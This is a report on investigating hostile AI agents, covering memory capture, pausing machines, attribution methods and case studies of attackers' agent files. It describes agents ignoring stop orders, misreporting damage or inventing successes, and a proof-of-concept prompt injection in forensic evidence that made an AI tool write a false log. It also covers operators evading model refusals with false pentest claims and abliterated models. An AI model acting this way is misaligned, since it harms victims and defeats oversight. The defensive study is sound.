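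Once the program stops, the chance of recovering a prompt that nobody logged is mostly gone. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of three popular programs for running models, concludes that the only way to recover such a prompt may be to capture live memory, or the part of it that the computer has moved to disk.

Memory may also contain keys. During the WannaCry outbreak, the researcher Adrien Guinet found that on some older versions of Windows, the numbers needed to rebuild the decryption key stayed in memory after the worm had encrypted the files. Victims could sometimes recover everything without paying, but only if they had not restarted their computers. An agent's memory may contain the key to its operator's account with a model provider, the passwords it has stolen, and the keys needed to read recordings of its encrypted traffic. It may also contain output from a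 command that has just finished, which the harness has not yet saved.

Some records disappear on a schedule. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when its logging starts, so an investigator who restarts the agent to see what it does may destroy them. OpenClaw also keeps a register of its sub-agents, the helpers that handle parts of a task. By default, it removes each entry an hour after creation, but under some settings it does so as soon as the helper finishes.

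### Pulling the plug and the alternatives

Cutting the power stops an agent at once but wipes memory and drops every connection. It can also erase temporary files, which many Linux systems keep in memory. OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to the temporary folder, so these may be lost too. A normal shutdown can be worse, because the operating system may clear any memory it has saved to disk, and the intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence.

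| Action | What it stops | What it preserves | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Everything on the machine | The disk, including any memory saved to it | Memory and connections; open files may be corrupt |
| Shut down normally | Everything on the machine | Most of the disk | Memory, connections and some temporary files; may run the attacker's clean-up scripts |
| Disconnect the network | Contact with the operator, other machines and any remote model | Memory and disk | The agent keeps running and may overwrite or erase evidence |
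| Revoke credentials | Use of the accounts concerned | Memory and disk | The agent may have other access, and failed logins may alert it |
| Pause and snapshot the virtual machine | Everything on the machine | Memory and disk at a single moment | Live connections, and often the memory of graphics chips |

Pausing the virtual machine is usually the best choice where possible. The software that controls the virtual machine runs outside it, so it can stop all the programs inside together, before any can react. On a physical server, an investigator can suspend the agent's process and copy its memory, but any companion program keeps running and may detect the suspension.

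If a provider hosts the agent's model, disconnecting the network stops the harness from reaching it, so the agent cannot improvise. Ordinary code in the harness still runs, however. Brezinski and Killalea warned in 2002 that disconnecting a machine could trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it detects that it is offline.

### Advice for the first hours

The official guides above predate AI agents. Newer advice deals with agents directly, but none of it has the same standing. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026) is a proposal from a small project, which calls it "not yet battle-tested". It recommends the mildest step that stops the harm. The responder should start by revoking the agent's credentials, then disconnect the network, then suspend the process, and kill it only if nothing else works. Before taking any of these steps, the responder should watch the agent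 for 60 seconds if it is safe to do so, because its behavior is evidence.

Under the same playbook, responders should not begin by asking the agent why it acted, because its answer may be invented and may distort everyone's memory of the event. In a 2025 case, an agent from the software company Replit falsely claimed that the damage it had done was irreversible. In a 2026 case, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting email despite repeated orders to stop, and its user had to kill the process at the computer itself.

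The playbook in AI Investigations is for organizations whose own agents have gone wrong. Such an organization granted the agent its credentials and can revoke them all. The victim of an attack knows about only some of the attacking agent's credentials, and the operator may have set the agent up to react when a login fails. If a hostile agent is running on a virtual machine, it therefore makes more sense to pause the machine first and revoke credentials immediately afterwards.

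Other recent work focuses on stopping AI systems rather than preserving them. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher's proposed framework is not a guide to handling evidence either.

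### Self-erasure and what survives it

A builder might make an agent erase itself to keep a captor from learning the builder's methods or reusing its tools, or to keep an agent that has slipped out of its operator's control from doing damage nobody ordered. The report that introduced the term HACCA discusses automatic self-destruction as a safeguard in both cases. Because the operator may be out of contact, the agent would have to carry its own trigger, perhaps in a separate component that detects tampering or strange behaviour. The report argues that these mechanisms should err on the side of termination, but also says that many of the safeguards it proposes are immature or untested.

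A mechanism that errs toward erasing the agent will sometimes do so on a false alarm, and a clumsy inspection could easily trigger it. Defenders therefore have good reason to pause the machine from outside before they examine anything.

Self-erasure also works only on what the agent can reach. In 2012, shortly after researchers exposed an espionage program called Flame, its operators ordered some infected computers to delete it and overwrite the space it had occupied. By then researchers had copies, and they later examined its command servers.

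An agent leaves traces on many systems that belong to other people. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, notes that using a tool can create network traces and log entries as well as its intended result. If an agent on a company server deletes itself, the firewall may still have a record of its connections, the database may have a record of its queries, and the model provider may have its prompts. An agent with stolen administrator rights could delete some of those records too, so defenders should send copies of their logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow deletions.

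AI Investigations advises asking providers on the first day to preserve the relevant records, because they may keep their logs for 30 days or less. Investigators should also record exactly which model and version the agent was using. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may silently update or retire a model before anyone examines it. Even the same version may respond differently to the same input, so rerunning the agent cannot replace a record of what it did.

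### The first hour

Suppose at 02:10 UTC a company's monitoring system flags one of its virtual servers. The server is querying the customer database and sending a steady stream of requests to an AI provider the company does not use. An intruder has installed a harness on the server, which has 64 GB of memory and a 2 TB disk.

| Minutes | What the team does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Notes the time, opens an evidence log, and records connections and traffic from the network equipment | Logging in to the server would change its memory and might alert the agent |
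| 4–6 | Turns off automatic replacement of the server, then pauses it | Management software may treat a paused server as broken and delete it |
| 6–12 | Saves the memory and takes a disk snapshot | At 1 GB a second, the memory takes just over a minute |
| 12–20 | Revokes every credential that the server stored or used, and ends open sessions | The operator or another copy of the agent may have the same credentials |
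| 20–30 | Computes hashes, has a second person check them, and moves a copy to restricted storage | The chain of custody starts here |
| 30–45 | Exports firewall, database and login records, and searches other machines for similar connections | Some logs expire quickly, and the agent may have spread |
| 45–60 | Searches a working copy of the memory for the provider's account key and sends the provider a preservation request | The provider can use the key to find the account |

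If the agent had been deleting files, the team should have paused the server immediately, even though it would have lost the first four minutes of recording. Copying the whole disk at 200 MB a second would take nearly three hours, but the team can do that later because it has the snapshot. Meanwhile, the company can run its business on a clean replacement once it has closed the route the intruder used.

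The pause comes at about 02:16. If the harness were OpenClaw with default settings, its register might still list helpers that started after about 01:16. If the team had watched for another hour, most of those entries could have disappeared.

### Keeping a captured agent safely

A copy of an agent can resume its attack. If investigators restart a paused machine, it continues from the instruction where it stopped and tries to reconnect. Copying only the agent's folder can also be unsafe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, an attack in May 2026 that compromised about 323 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware added start-up commands to the settings of a coding agent and a code editor. An analyst who opened a copy of the project folder in that editor, or started an agent session there, could therefore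 run the malware again, and it would then steal credentials and look for other projects to infect.

Investigators should examine such files as plain text or on an isolated computer, and run the agent only in a closed test network with no working credentials. Clearing the agent's conversation history does not make the copy safe, because the start-up commands are in separate files.

Text in a captured agent can also mislead the AI tools investigators use to analyse it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) tested this with a disk image containing planted notes. The notes contained instructions for any AI agent that read them to write a log in the analyst's working folder, stating that the disk was faulty and its data unreliable. Whoever planted the notes could not have known where that folder was, but the AI assistant searched for a place where it had permission to write and put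 the false log there. This was a proof of concept, so it gives little indication of how often such attacks would succeed.

An AI tool used to analyze evidence may follow instructions it finds there. This risk may be higher with a captured agent than with an ordinary disk, because the agent's prompts and memory files consist largely of instructions to an AI model, even when nobody has set a trap. The tool should have read access only to a copy of the evidence and no permission to change the case file. If it reports that the evidence is damaged or worthless, a person should check that finding against the original hashes.

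Thieves may also want the captured agent, which could contain unpublished attack methods, working passwords and data stolen from other victims. WannaCry spread widely partly because it used EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and unknown hackers had leaked a month earlier. A laboratory with a collection of captured agents would be an attractive target because attackers could reuse stolen tools in the same way.

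The ISO/IEC standard defines an evidence preservation facility as a secure place, and warns against exposure to magnetic fields, dust, vibration and moisture. A captured agent also needs encrypted storage with no network connection. Brezinski and Killalea recommend extremely restricted access and a way to detect unauthorised entry. Investigators can reduce the damage from a theft by storing the weights, harness and credentials on separate drives, encrypted under different keys, so that no single stolen drive contains a working system. Most analysts will need only the transcripts and logs, and can work from copies while the runnable agent stays in storage.

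## Tracing captured malware and servers to their builders

Investigators with a safe copy of an attacker's software can search it for traces of the people who made it. They have done this with ordinary malware for decades, and the same methods apply to an agent's harness, any implant it leaves behind and the command server it reports to. Most of the methods rely on finding something the attacker has used before, so they work best on attackers who often reuse things.

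### Six older methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code without running it | The malware file | Functions, passwords, server addresses | The author has encrypted the file, so the real code appears only when it runs |
| Running it in isolation | The file and a disposable computer | Files changed, servers contacted | The malware does nothing because it detects the test or does not find its target |
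| Compiler and language traces | Details that programming tools leave in the file | Hints about the builder's language, time zone and tools | Builders can forge them, and millions of people share a language |
| Matching reused code | The file and a collection of older malware | Older malware with the same functions | The shared code is public, sold or stolen |
| Domain and certificate records | Server addresses found in the malware | Other servers, sometimes an account or a name | The server belongs to another victim, or the name is false |
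| Operators' habits | Logs from several intrusions | Working hours, favourite commands, mistakes | Another group has the same habits or imitates them |

Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into the machine code that a processor runs. Analysts usually have only the machine code, so they use tools to turn it back into readable instructions. This lets them see the whole program, including parts that never run. They can also run the malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they record its actions. This reveals only the parts that run, but encrypted malware has to decrypt itself to work, so a sandbox can expose code that analysts could not read in the file.

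Compilers and word processors also record details of the computer they run on. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Careto, an espionage program with command servers scattered around the world, mostly in non-Spanish-speaking countries. Its developers had worked on computers with Spanish settings, used a folder name containing "pruebas" (tests), and chosen slang that researchers at the security company Kaspersky thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Even if those traces are genuine, they do not identify a single country, because Spanish is an official language in about twenty.

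Matching code can link malware to its builders more firmly. Duqu, an espionage program discovered in 2011, shared important modules with Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Few people had access to that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same programmers wrote both. However, the security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several hacking groups. A match with such software identifies its builder but may mislead investigators about who used it.

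Investigators can search records of which domain names have pointed to a server, who registered them, and which certificates the server has presented to prove its identity. If the same certificate appears on a second server, they can search that server's records too, and continue this way until they reach a real name. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started from the handle "cpyy", found it in registration data alongside the name Chen Ping, then found Chen's online photo album. Pictures in a folder named "office" matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, but note that security companies disagree about how useful research into online personas is. Certificates can also lead investigators to a victim rather than the builder. Parts of Stuxnet carried valid digital signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies,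 apparently because someone had stolen their signing keys.

People also keep routines that can help identify them. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors described malware that contacted its servers during Shanghai business hours and stopped for lunch, nights and weekends. A single lapse can be more useful than months of routine. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous revealed the real address of the computer by forgetting to turn on the anonymity service Tor before joining a chat that the FBI was monitoring.

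### Schemes for organising the evidence

An investigation can produce thousands of such details, and analysts use several schemes to organise them. The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, describes every event in an attack with four linked features: an adversary, a capability, infrastructure and a victim. Analysts use the features they know to find the others. For example, malware (the capability) may contain the address of a command server (infrastructure), and that server's logs may list other victims. Events that share a feature may belong to the same campaign.

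The model distinguishes the operator from the customer who benefits, but has no separate corner for a builder who is neither. Analysts who use it for agents therefore need to record who built the harness separately from who ran it. Rid and Buchanan also warn that the model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model organises questions, rather than events, into three levels. At the technical level, analysts ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they compare rival explanations of what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have prepared it. At the strategic level, officials ask who is responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because analysts can rarely infer a motive from exploit code. They can start at any level. Rid and Buchanan also treat explaining the result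 to the public as part of attribution.

Attribution at the higher levels usually needs evidence from outside the computers. When intruders stole data from the US military and other agencies in the late 1990s, in an operation known as Moonlight Maze, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

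Timo Steffens's MICTIC scheme, from a 2020 book on attribution, sorts evidence by where it comes from. The letters stand for malware, infrastructure, control servers, telemetry, intelligence and *cui bono*, Latin for "who benefits". Security companies collect malware and telemetry from their customers, police can seize control servers, and intelligence agencies can intercept communications. The scheme helps an investigator see which evidence is missing and whom to ask for it. It also helps detect deception, since an attacker would have to forge matching evidence of several kinds.

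### WannaCry: from shared code to a name

Three days after the WannaCry outbreak began in May 2017, Google security researcher Neel Mehta pointed out that a February version of WannaCry shared code with Contopee, malware that hackers had used against banks. The shared code disguised the malware's traffic as TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. A computer that opens a TLS connection first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, each identified by a two-byte number. The malware contained a table of 75 such numbers and picked 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 at random for each connection, which made its traffic harder for security software to block.

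An FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) explains why this match mattered. The FBI found 19 samples that used the same table in the same way. All had other links to WannaCry or to the Lazarus Group, the security industry's name for the hackers behind attacks on Sony Pictures and Bangladesh's central bank. Malware from some of the group's other break-ins contained the table but no code that used it. An imitator would have had little reason to copy an unused table, except to plant a false clue. The most likely explanation was that the programmers had built all these programs from one private library and included the table by accident.

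The affidavit considers two alternatives. Someone might have altered an existing program's machine code, but a substantial addition shifts the memory addresses the program depends on, and correcting them takes a lot of work. Or someone might have reconstructed source code from the machine code, changed it and recompiled it, but the result would have looked noticeably different. The FBI concluded that one group had probably written everything, or that the authors at least had direct access to the same unpublished source code. This doesn't rule out that some of them stole the code or were given it privately.

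The table was in the February version, so the FBI also had to connect that version to the one that spread worldwide in May. Most components were nearly identical, and the passwords inside the three known versions were "wcry@123", "wcry@2016" and "WNcry@2ol7". The ransom notes of the second and third versions both listed "Messi" as the author. Someone had spent 156 minutes editing the earlier note and only four editing the later one, which suggests that the earlier note was the template.

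Other traces were weaker. The author's computer had Korean fonts, and its clock may have been set nine hours ahead of UTC. That is South Korea's time zone, but North Korea had moved its clocks half an hour behind it in 2015. The code that made the May version spread so fast didn't help identify who built it either. The security company BAE Systems reported that some of it was probably copied from code that another company, RiskSense, had published three days before the outbreak and that anyone could have used.

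The code led investigators to a group, but to find an individual they needed records from email and social media companies. The FBI used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries. The trail to a named person ran roughly as follows:

1. The malware that delivered the second version of WannaCry took its orders through a hijacked computer. The hackers had also used that computer to open an email account connected with their other break-ins.
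2. Several accounts used in those break-ins shared devices or registration details with accounts in the name of Kim Hyon Woo, which was probably an alias.
3. The Kim accounts had numerous connections to accounts at Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company that also did ordinary programming for paying clients.
4. Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at Chosun Expo, had used some of the company's accounts under his real name while working in China.

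The hackers tried to keep their attack accounts separate from the company's, but did not fully succeed. Prosecutors filed charges against Park on 8 June 2018 and made them public in September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) added two more North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il.

The complaint accuses Park of belonging to the conspiracy behind the attacks, a weaker claim than saying he personally wrote WannaCry. Its affidavit only has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and Park has not stood trial.

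### Stuxnet: from target settings to a purpose

WannaCry demanded a ransom but had no automatic way to match a payment to the victim's decryption key, so the code alone does not show whether its builders mainly wanted money or disruption. Stuxnet's code showed a very specific purpose but did not identify who built it.

Stuxnet was discovered in June 2010. It spread between Windows computers but attacked only certain Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that operate motors and valves. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists what Stuxnet checked for before acting: particular controller models, frequency drives (which set a motor's speed) made by Vacon or Fararo Paya, and drive frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz. At those frequencies, a motor that turns once per cycle would run at 48,420 to 72,600 revolutions a minute. Few industrial machines run that fast,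 but the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium do, and Fararo Paya is an Iranian company.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the more complex of Stuxnet's two payloads took over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. That system isolated failing centrifuges and released excess gas, and the payload was meant to raise the pressure until the rotors broke. Each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and Langner's team found almost the same arrangement in the attack code. One controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

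Analysts could not have reached this result from the code alone, because the numbers meant nothing to someone who did not know the plant. Official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit helped because they showed the control-room screens. Someone had uploaded a sample with this payload to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would have discovered this attack without the later, less stealthy version. Investigators can hold a captured system for years without learning its purpose if they do not know what its target looks like.

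The settings are strong evidence of intent but cannot show how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* compared the suspected damage with data from nuclear inspectors. A thousand centrifuges would have made up about six cascades, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. But Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

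Stuxnet's code narrowed the list of possible builders. Rid and Buchanan note that the builders needed detailed knowledge of the plant, four or five software flaws still unknown to the manufacturers, and probably real centrifuges of the Iranian type for testing. Few governments had all of these. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, thought the code's careful checks of its target suggested the influence of Washington lawyers.

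But the builders' names came mostly from human sources. In June 2012 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet in an operation code-named Olympic Games. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

### What AI agents change

Programmers reuse code to save time. If a model instead writes a new program for each attack, investigators may find no shared function to match and no leftover table like the one in WannaCry. The compiler traces will reflect whatever computer the agent used, perhaps a rented server, and the text will be in whatever language the operator requests. Code matching could also produce more false links, since one model may write similar code for unrelated attackers who ask for the same thing.

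Agents also weaken part of the FBI's argument about WannaCry. Rewriting someone else's compiled program was implausible partly because it would have taken so much work, and a capable model can do much of that work. In future cases, investigators will have less reason to assume that two programs with the same unusual function came from people with access to the same source code.

Analysts can still read fresh code and run it in a sandbox to learn what it does and which servers it contacts, but they may have to start again with every sample. The harness is probably a better target for code matching than the programs the agent writes, because an operator has little reason to rebuild it for each attack. If investigators capture the harness, they can compare it with older ones in the usual way.

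If the harness is a public tool, such as CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX, a match identifies only the tool's developer. Investigators then have to look at what each user added, such as server addresses, account keys and settings.

An attacker's habits also become weaker evidence of identity when unrelated attackers use the same agent, because they then act alike. Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, an article from a security company, makes this point without measurements, but a hypothetical case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose investigators think there is a 5% chance that a certain group is behind an attack, then find a sequence of steps that appears in 90% of that group's attacks and 3% of everyone else's. The probability rises to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0285), or about 61%. If a popular agent causes the sequence to appear in 60% of other attackers' attacks, the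 same finding raises the probability only to about 7%.

One attacker may also look like several, even without switching models, if the agent chooses a different route into each network.

The difficulty of an attack will also become a less reliable clue to who built it. Stuxnet required so much preparation that it pointed to a government. Langner argued in 2013 that copycats would not need a nation's resources, because they could reuse Stuxnet's tactics against easier targets. If agents supply the expertise, a sophisticated attack would be even weaker evidence of state involvement.

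An agent's code may also reveal less about its purpose. Stuxnet had to carry a description of its target because it worked on equipment with no reliable connection to its operators. An agent in contact with its operator can receive its target later, and its purpose may then appear only in its instructions and logs. An agent that has to work offline must carry its instructions, which may be much easier to understand than Stuxnet's tables of numbers.

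Domain records, payments and the choice of victims should remain more useful as evidence, because somebody still has to obtain servers and decide what to steal, whichever program carries out the attack. Conscia expects investigators to rely more on who the victims are, when the attacks happen and what information the attacker repeatedly looks for. Domain and payment records will be less useful if agents begin to rent their own servers with stolen money, because the payments may then lead only to another victim.

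### How well AI systems do this analysis

Investigators can also use AI for attribution. In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) tested a system in which several AI agents search a library of 2,199 reports on past attacks and then name the most likely group. They gave it details from 30 newer reports that were not in the library, and turned off web search so that it could not look up the answers. GPT-4o, the best model at naming the group, picked the right one from more than 150 known groups in 63% of cases, or 73% when allowed a second guess. Its first guess at the country was right 87% of the time.

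In some of its errors, the system identified the right country but the wrong group. It confused two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29, and named the North Korean group Kimsuky when the right answer was Lazarus, which is also North Korean.

These results are less impressive than they look. With only 30 cases, a score of 63% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 78%. Each model also had three attempts at each case, and one correct answer counted as a success. Most importantly, human analysts had already done the hardest work. The inputs came from their finished reports and included the names of malware, some of it closely associated with one group. The system also chooses from a list of known groups, so it could not identify an agent's builder if that builder had never attacked anyone before.

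A test that started from raw evidence gave much worse results. For *CFA-Bench*, De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked vulnerable software in a laboratory, recorded the network traffic and gave the recordings of 20 incidents to GPT-4o agents. The agents had to work out what happened, a step that comes before working out who did it. The best of three agent designs identified the attacked service 42% of the time and the exact vulnerability 14% of the time.

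Every design was right at most 24% of the time when judging whether the attack had succeeded. Since 15 of the 20 attacks did succeed, an agent that always answered yes would have scored 75%. De Santis and colleagues scored the output by simple pattern matching, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. The simplest design did best on three of the four questions.

Both tests used models now far behind the best available, so current systems would probably score much higher, though more recent work suggests that some of the difficulties persist. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested models on tasks from threat analysts' daily work and found that the models could save people a lot of time. But the models still struggled to select the important reports without missing any, and to match an attacker's actions to the standard catalogue of techniques. Many attribution tools use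 those techniques as input, so a matching error can lead them to identify the wrong group.

*LCC-LLM* (2026) warns that general-purpose models may also invent threat claims or technical details when they analyse malware. It proposes tying the model's conclusions to evidence from the code and to verified threat reports. This would let a person check the conclusions, which is often difficult now. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet ones whose behaviour others can audit. An analyst who uses such a tool should ask it where in the file each claimed match appears, then check those locations.

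## What attackers' own agent files reveal

An agent's files can record its orders, reasoning and results in plain language, so investigators may have less to infer from code. Security companies obtained several such sets of files in 2026, often because attackers had left them on publicly accessible servers.

### What each kind of file can show

| File | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
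| System prompt | What the operator wanted and what limits applied | It may come from a public harness, or contain lies meant for the model |
| Skill files, which hold instructions for particular tasks | Which abilities the operator added | Many come bundled with the harness |
| Configuration | Which models the operator set up, and how the agent reached them | The operator may never have used some of them |
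| Memory notes | What the agent carried over from earlier sessions | The agent wrote them and may have been wrong |
| Session logs | Whether the operator or the agent chose each step | They may be incomplete, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened |
| Target lists and results | Whom the operator attacked, and perhaps why | The attacker may not have reached most of the list |
| Provider keys | Which account the agent used to reach the model | The account may belong to a reseller or another victim |

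Investigators can separate the builder's work from the operator's by downloading the public version of the harness and comparing the files. Files with matching hashes came from the builder. The operator wrote or changed the others, or got them from someone else. In the Zhuhai case described below, Unit 42 found three hacking skills. One, for getting around a model's refusals, came with the harness. The operator created the other two, one of which relied on the operator's own search script. Finding that script on another server would be much better evidence of a shared operator than finding the public harness there.

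A prompt may contain false claims because its author was trying to fool the model. In August 2026 the security company Dream described an attack on government agencies, probably in Taiwan, that used as many as eight agents at once. When the models refused some steps, the operators told them that the whole operation was authorized penetration testing, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. In a real penetration test, an organization agrees to be attacked to find its weaknesses, so investigators can check such a claim by asking the target whether it ordered a test.

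The language of a file is weaker evidence when a model may have written it, since the operator can request any language. The agents in the Taiwan case wrote internal status reports in Simplified Chinese, the standard in mainland China, and analysis of the targets in Traditional Chinese, the standard in Taiwan. The internal reports are the better clue, because the operators presumably meant to read them. Messages that a person typed are better still, since they may contain that person's slang and spelling mistakes.

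Session logs are the best record of how far an agent acted alone. If a log contains one order followed by fifty actions, the agent probably chose most of those actions. But the operator may have given other orders in a separate session or edited the agent's memory notes. Investigators also need to check any success recorded in the log against the victim's records, because models sometimes invent results.

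A long target list reveals little about what an attacker wants, while a list of five ministries would reveal much more. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* found a text file of about 170,000 web addresses on a Chinese-speaking attacker's command server.

### Zhuhai: a file server the agent opened

Unit 42 described the most detailed public case on 30 July 2026. The operator controlled Hermes Agent, a public harness, through the messaging app Telegram and ran it with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In response to one Telegram command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed API keys, configuration files, attack scripts, target lists, the operator's command history and the agent's session logs. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous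 hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said the team could read the instructions the attacker had given the models.

One session, from 7 May 2026, shows the agent choosing its own targets:

1. It found a newly published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded public attack code.
2. It located 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but could not break into any. It noted: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0."
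3. It compared how widely ten families of products were used and picked n8n, a workflow program with 25,209 exposed installations in China.
4. It sampled about 100 of those, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. It could not break into them either, because their web forms required a login.

Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the initial task. This is good evidence that the agent changed targets by itself, though the recovered log ends before the session does. The operator did better working by hand, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 servers belonging to other organizations.

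AI may also have helped with some of the seemingly manual attacks. The operator had set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and given it full access to the folders where the attack scripts were developed. Unit 42 noted that the successful campaigns matched these folders, but it could not confirm that Codex had done anything there. The operator had turned off local storage of Codex's responses, and Unit 42 found no chat logs.

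The configuration files listed seven models or model families, including Anthropic's Claude, but the Claude Code history contained only ten entries, which were connection tests, model checks and a request to install software. Investigators who had the configuration files but not the logs might have reported that Claude took part in the attacks.

Unit 42 concluded that the operator was a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who used the names "knaithe" and "KnYuan". Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Unit 42 had moderate confidence in the location. Supporting evidence came from the operator's activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the operator maintained 1DayNews. This program collects reports of new software flaws, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts through Telegram. As in the "cpyy" case, investigators could connect the attacks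 to a person's public identity.

The purpose is less clear. The agent attacked servers in China indiscriminately, while the operator personally spent several days on a Malaysian government body and hid behind a proxy on later attempts. Unit 42 describes the operator as opportunistic. If Unit 42 had recovered only the agent's session, it would have missed the one target the operator seemed to care about.

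The operator had taken precautions, but they failed because the agent shared the wrong folder. Besides turning off response storage in Codex, the operator disabled an attribution setting in Claude Code, sent traffic from both tools through a third-party proxy and emptied folders of attack scripts after use. The operator also deleted a list of computers that had been attacked in bulk, so there may be more victims than are known.

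### BOSSAI: one operator and twelve agents

Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Some agents built and maintained the infrastructure while others looked for weaknesses and attacked, though their roles overlapped. The operator ran them all from a single environment, and Acronis could examine every part of it. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data.

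The files showed that one person was running 12 agents at once, which a victim might have mistaken for a team. They did not establish the operator's motive. Acronis found no clear affiliation or goal beyond breaking into as many organizations as possible. It presumes that the operator wanted money, but it also describes the attacks as espionage. The operator's location does not identify a sponsor either, and this operator had attacked emergency services in Taiwan itself.

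The files also recorded the models' refusals. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several repeatedly asked for proof that the work was legal and declined to help when the operator provided none. Chinese open-source models also refused, and explained cyber law to the operator. Prosecutors could use these exchanges as evidence, seldom found in malware, that the operator knew the attacks might be illegal.

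After these refusals, the operator switched to "abliterated" models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The operator ran them locally, so no provider has logs of those sessions. These models were less capable, and their mistakes made more work for the operator.

The BOSSAI agents had orders not to bother the operator, and they made some decisions the operator might not have made. For example, they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. Analysts often infer an attacker's purpose from the choice of victims, but the base's absence from the list of breached organizations reflects how the agents interpreted their orders. An analyst who saw only that list might wrongly conclude that the operator had no interest in military targets.

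### exploit_agent: Russian comments on a staging server

In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group claims to have found the first fully automated cyberattack. This claim also depends on files from an attacker's server. Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, reports that the attackers had left the server open by mistake. Investigators found a system there that they named exploit_agent, which connects several agents to commercial and locally run models. When a software company publishes a fix, exploit_agent compares the old and new code to find the flaw, writes an attack and runs it against systems that may lack the fix.

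Google did not name a group or state. Otto explains that Google based its attribution to Russian speakers on Russian-language comments in the code. One is an instruction in a configuration file to enter the API keys for "auto-exploitation" in that file and not in a chat.

That instruction may have come from an AI. Coding assistants often warn users not to paste keys into a conversation, and they usually write in the user's chosen language. If an assistant wrote the instruction, the comment shows only that somebody asked it for help in Russian. The comment would also be easy to fake. On this evidence, Google seems right to have drawn no conclusion beyond the language.

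The server also held victims' data, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This data is more useful than a target list because it shows where the attackers succeeded. But it does not reveal a sponsor, since either a criminal or an intelligence agency might want to break into a media company.

Otto reports that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion, while Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, describes human involvement as limited. They could both be right, because a person had to install the system and supply its keys even if it then worked alone. Investigators can tell from code that a system is able to run unattended, but they need session logs to know whether anyone intervened during a particular attack.

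### CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX and the problem of public tools

The security firm TrendAI examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against Japan. According to The Hacker News, they held tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and command histories, and the role of AI was different on each:

- On the first, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, from finding weaknesses to stealing data and writing reports. In a short period in October 2026 it tested at least 19 identifiable organizations, 16 or more of them in Japan.
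- On the second, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a model to speed up planning and write tools.
- On the third, AI had only helped to develop the tools and scripts of an experienced operator, who had run at least six campaigns since January.

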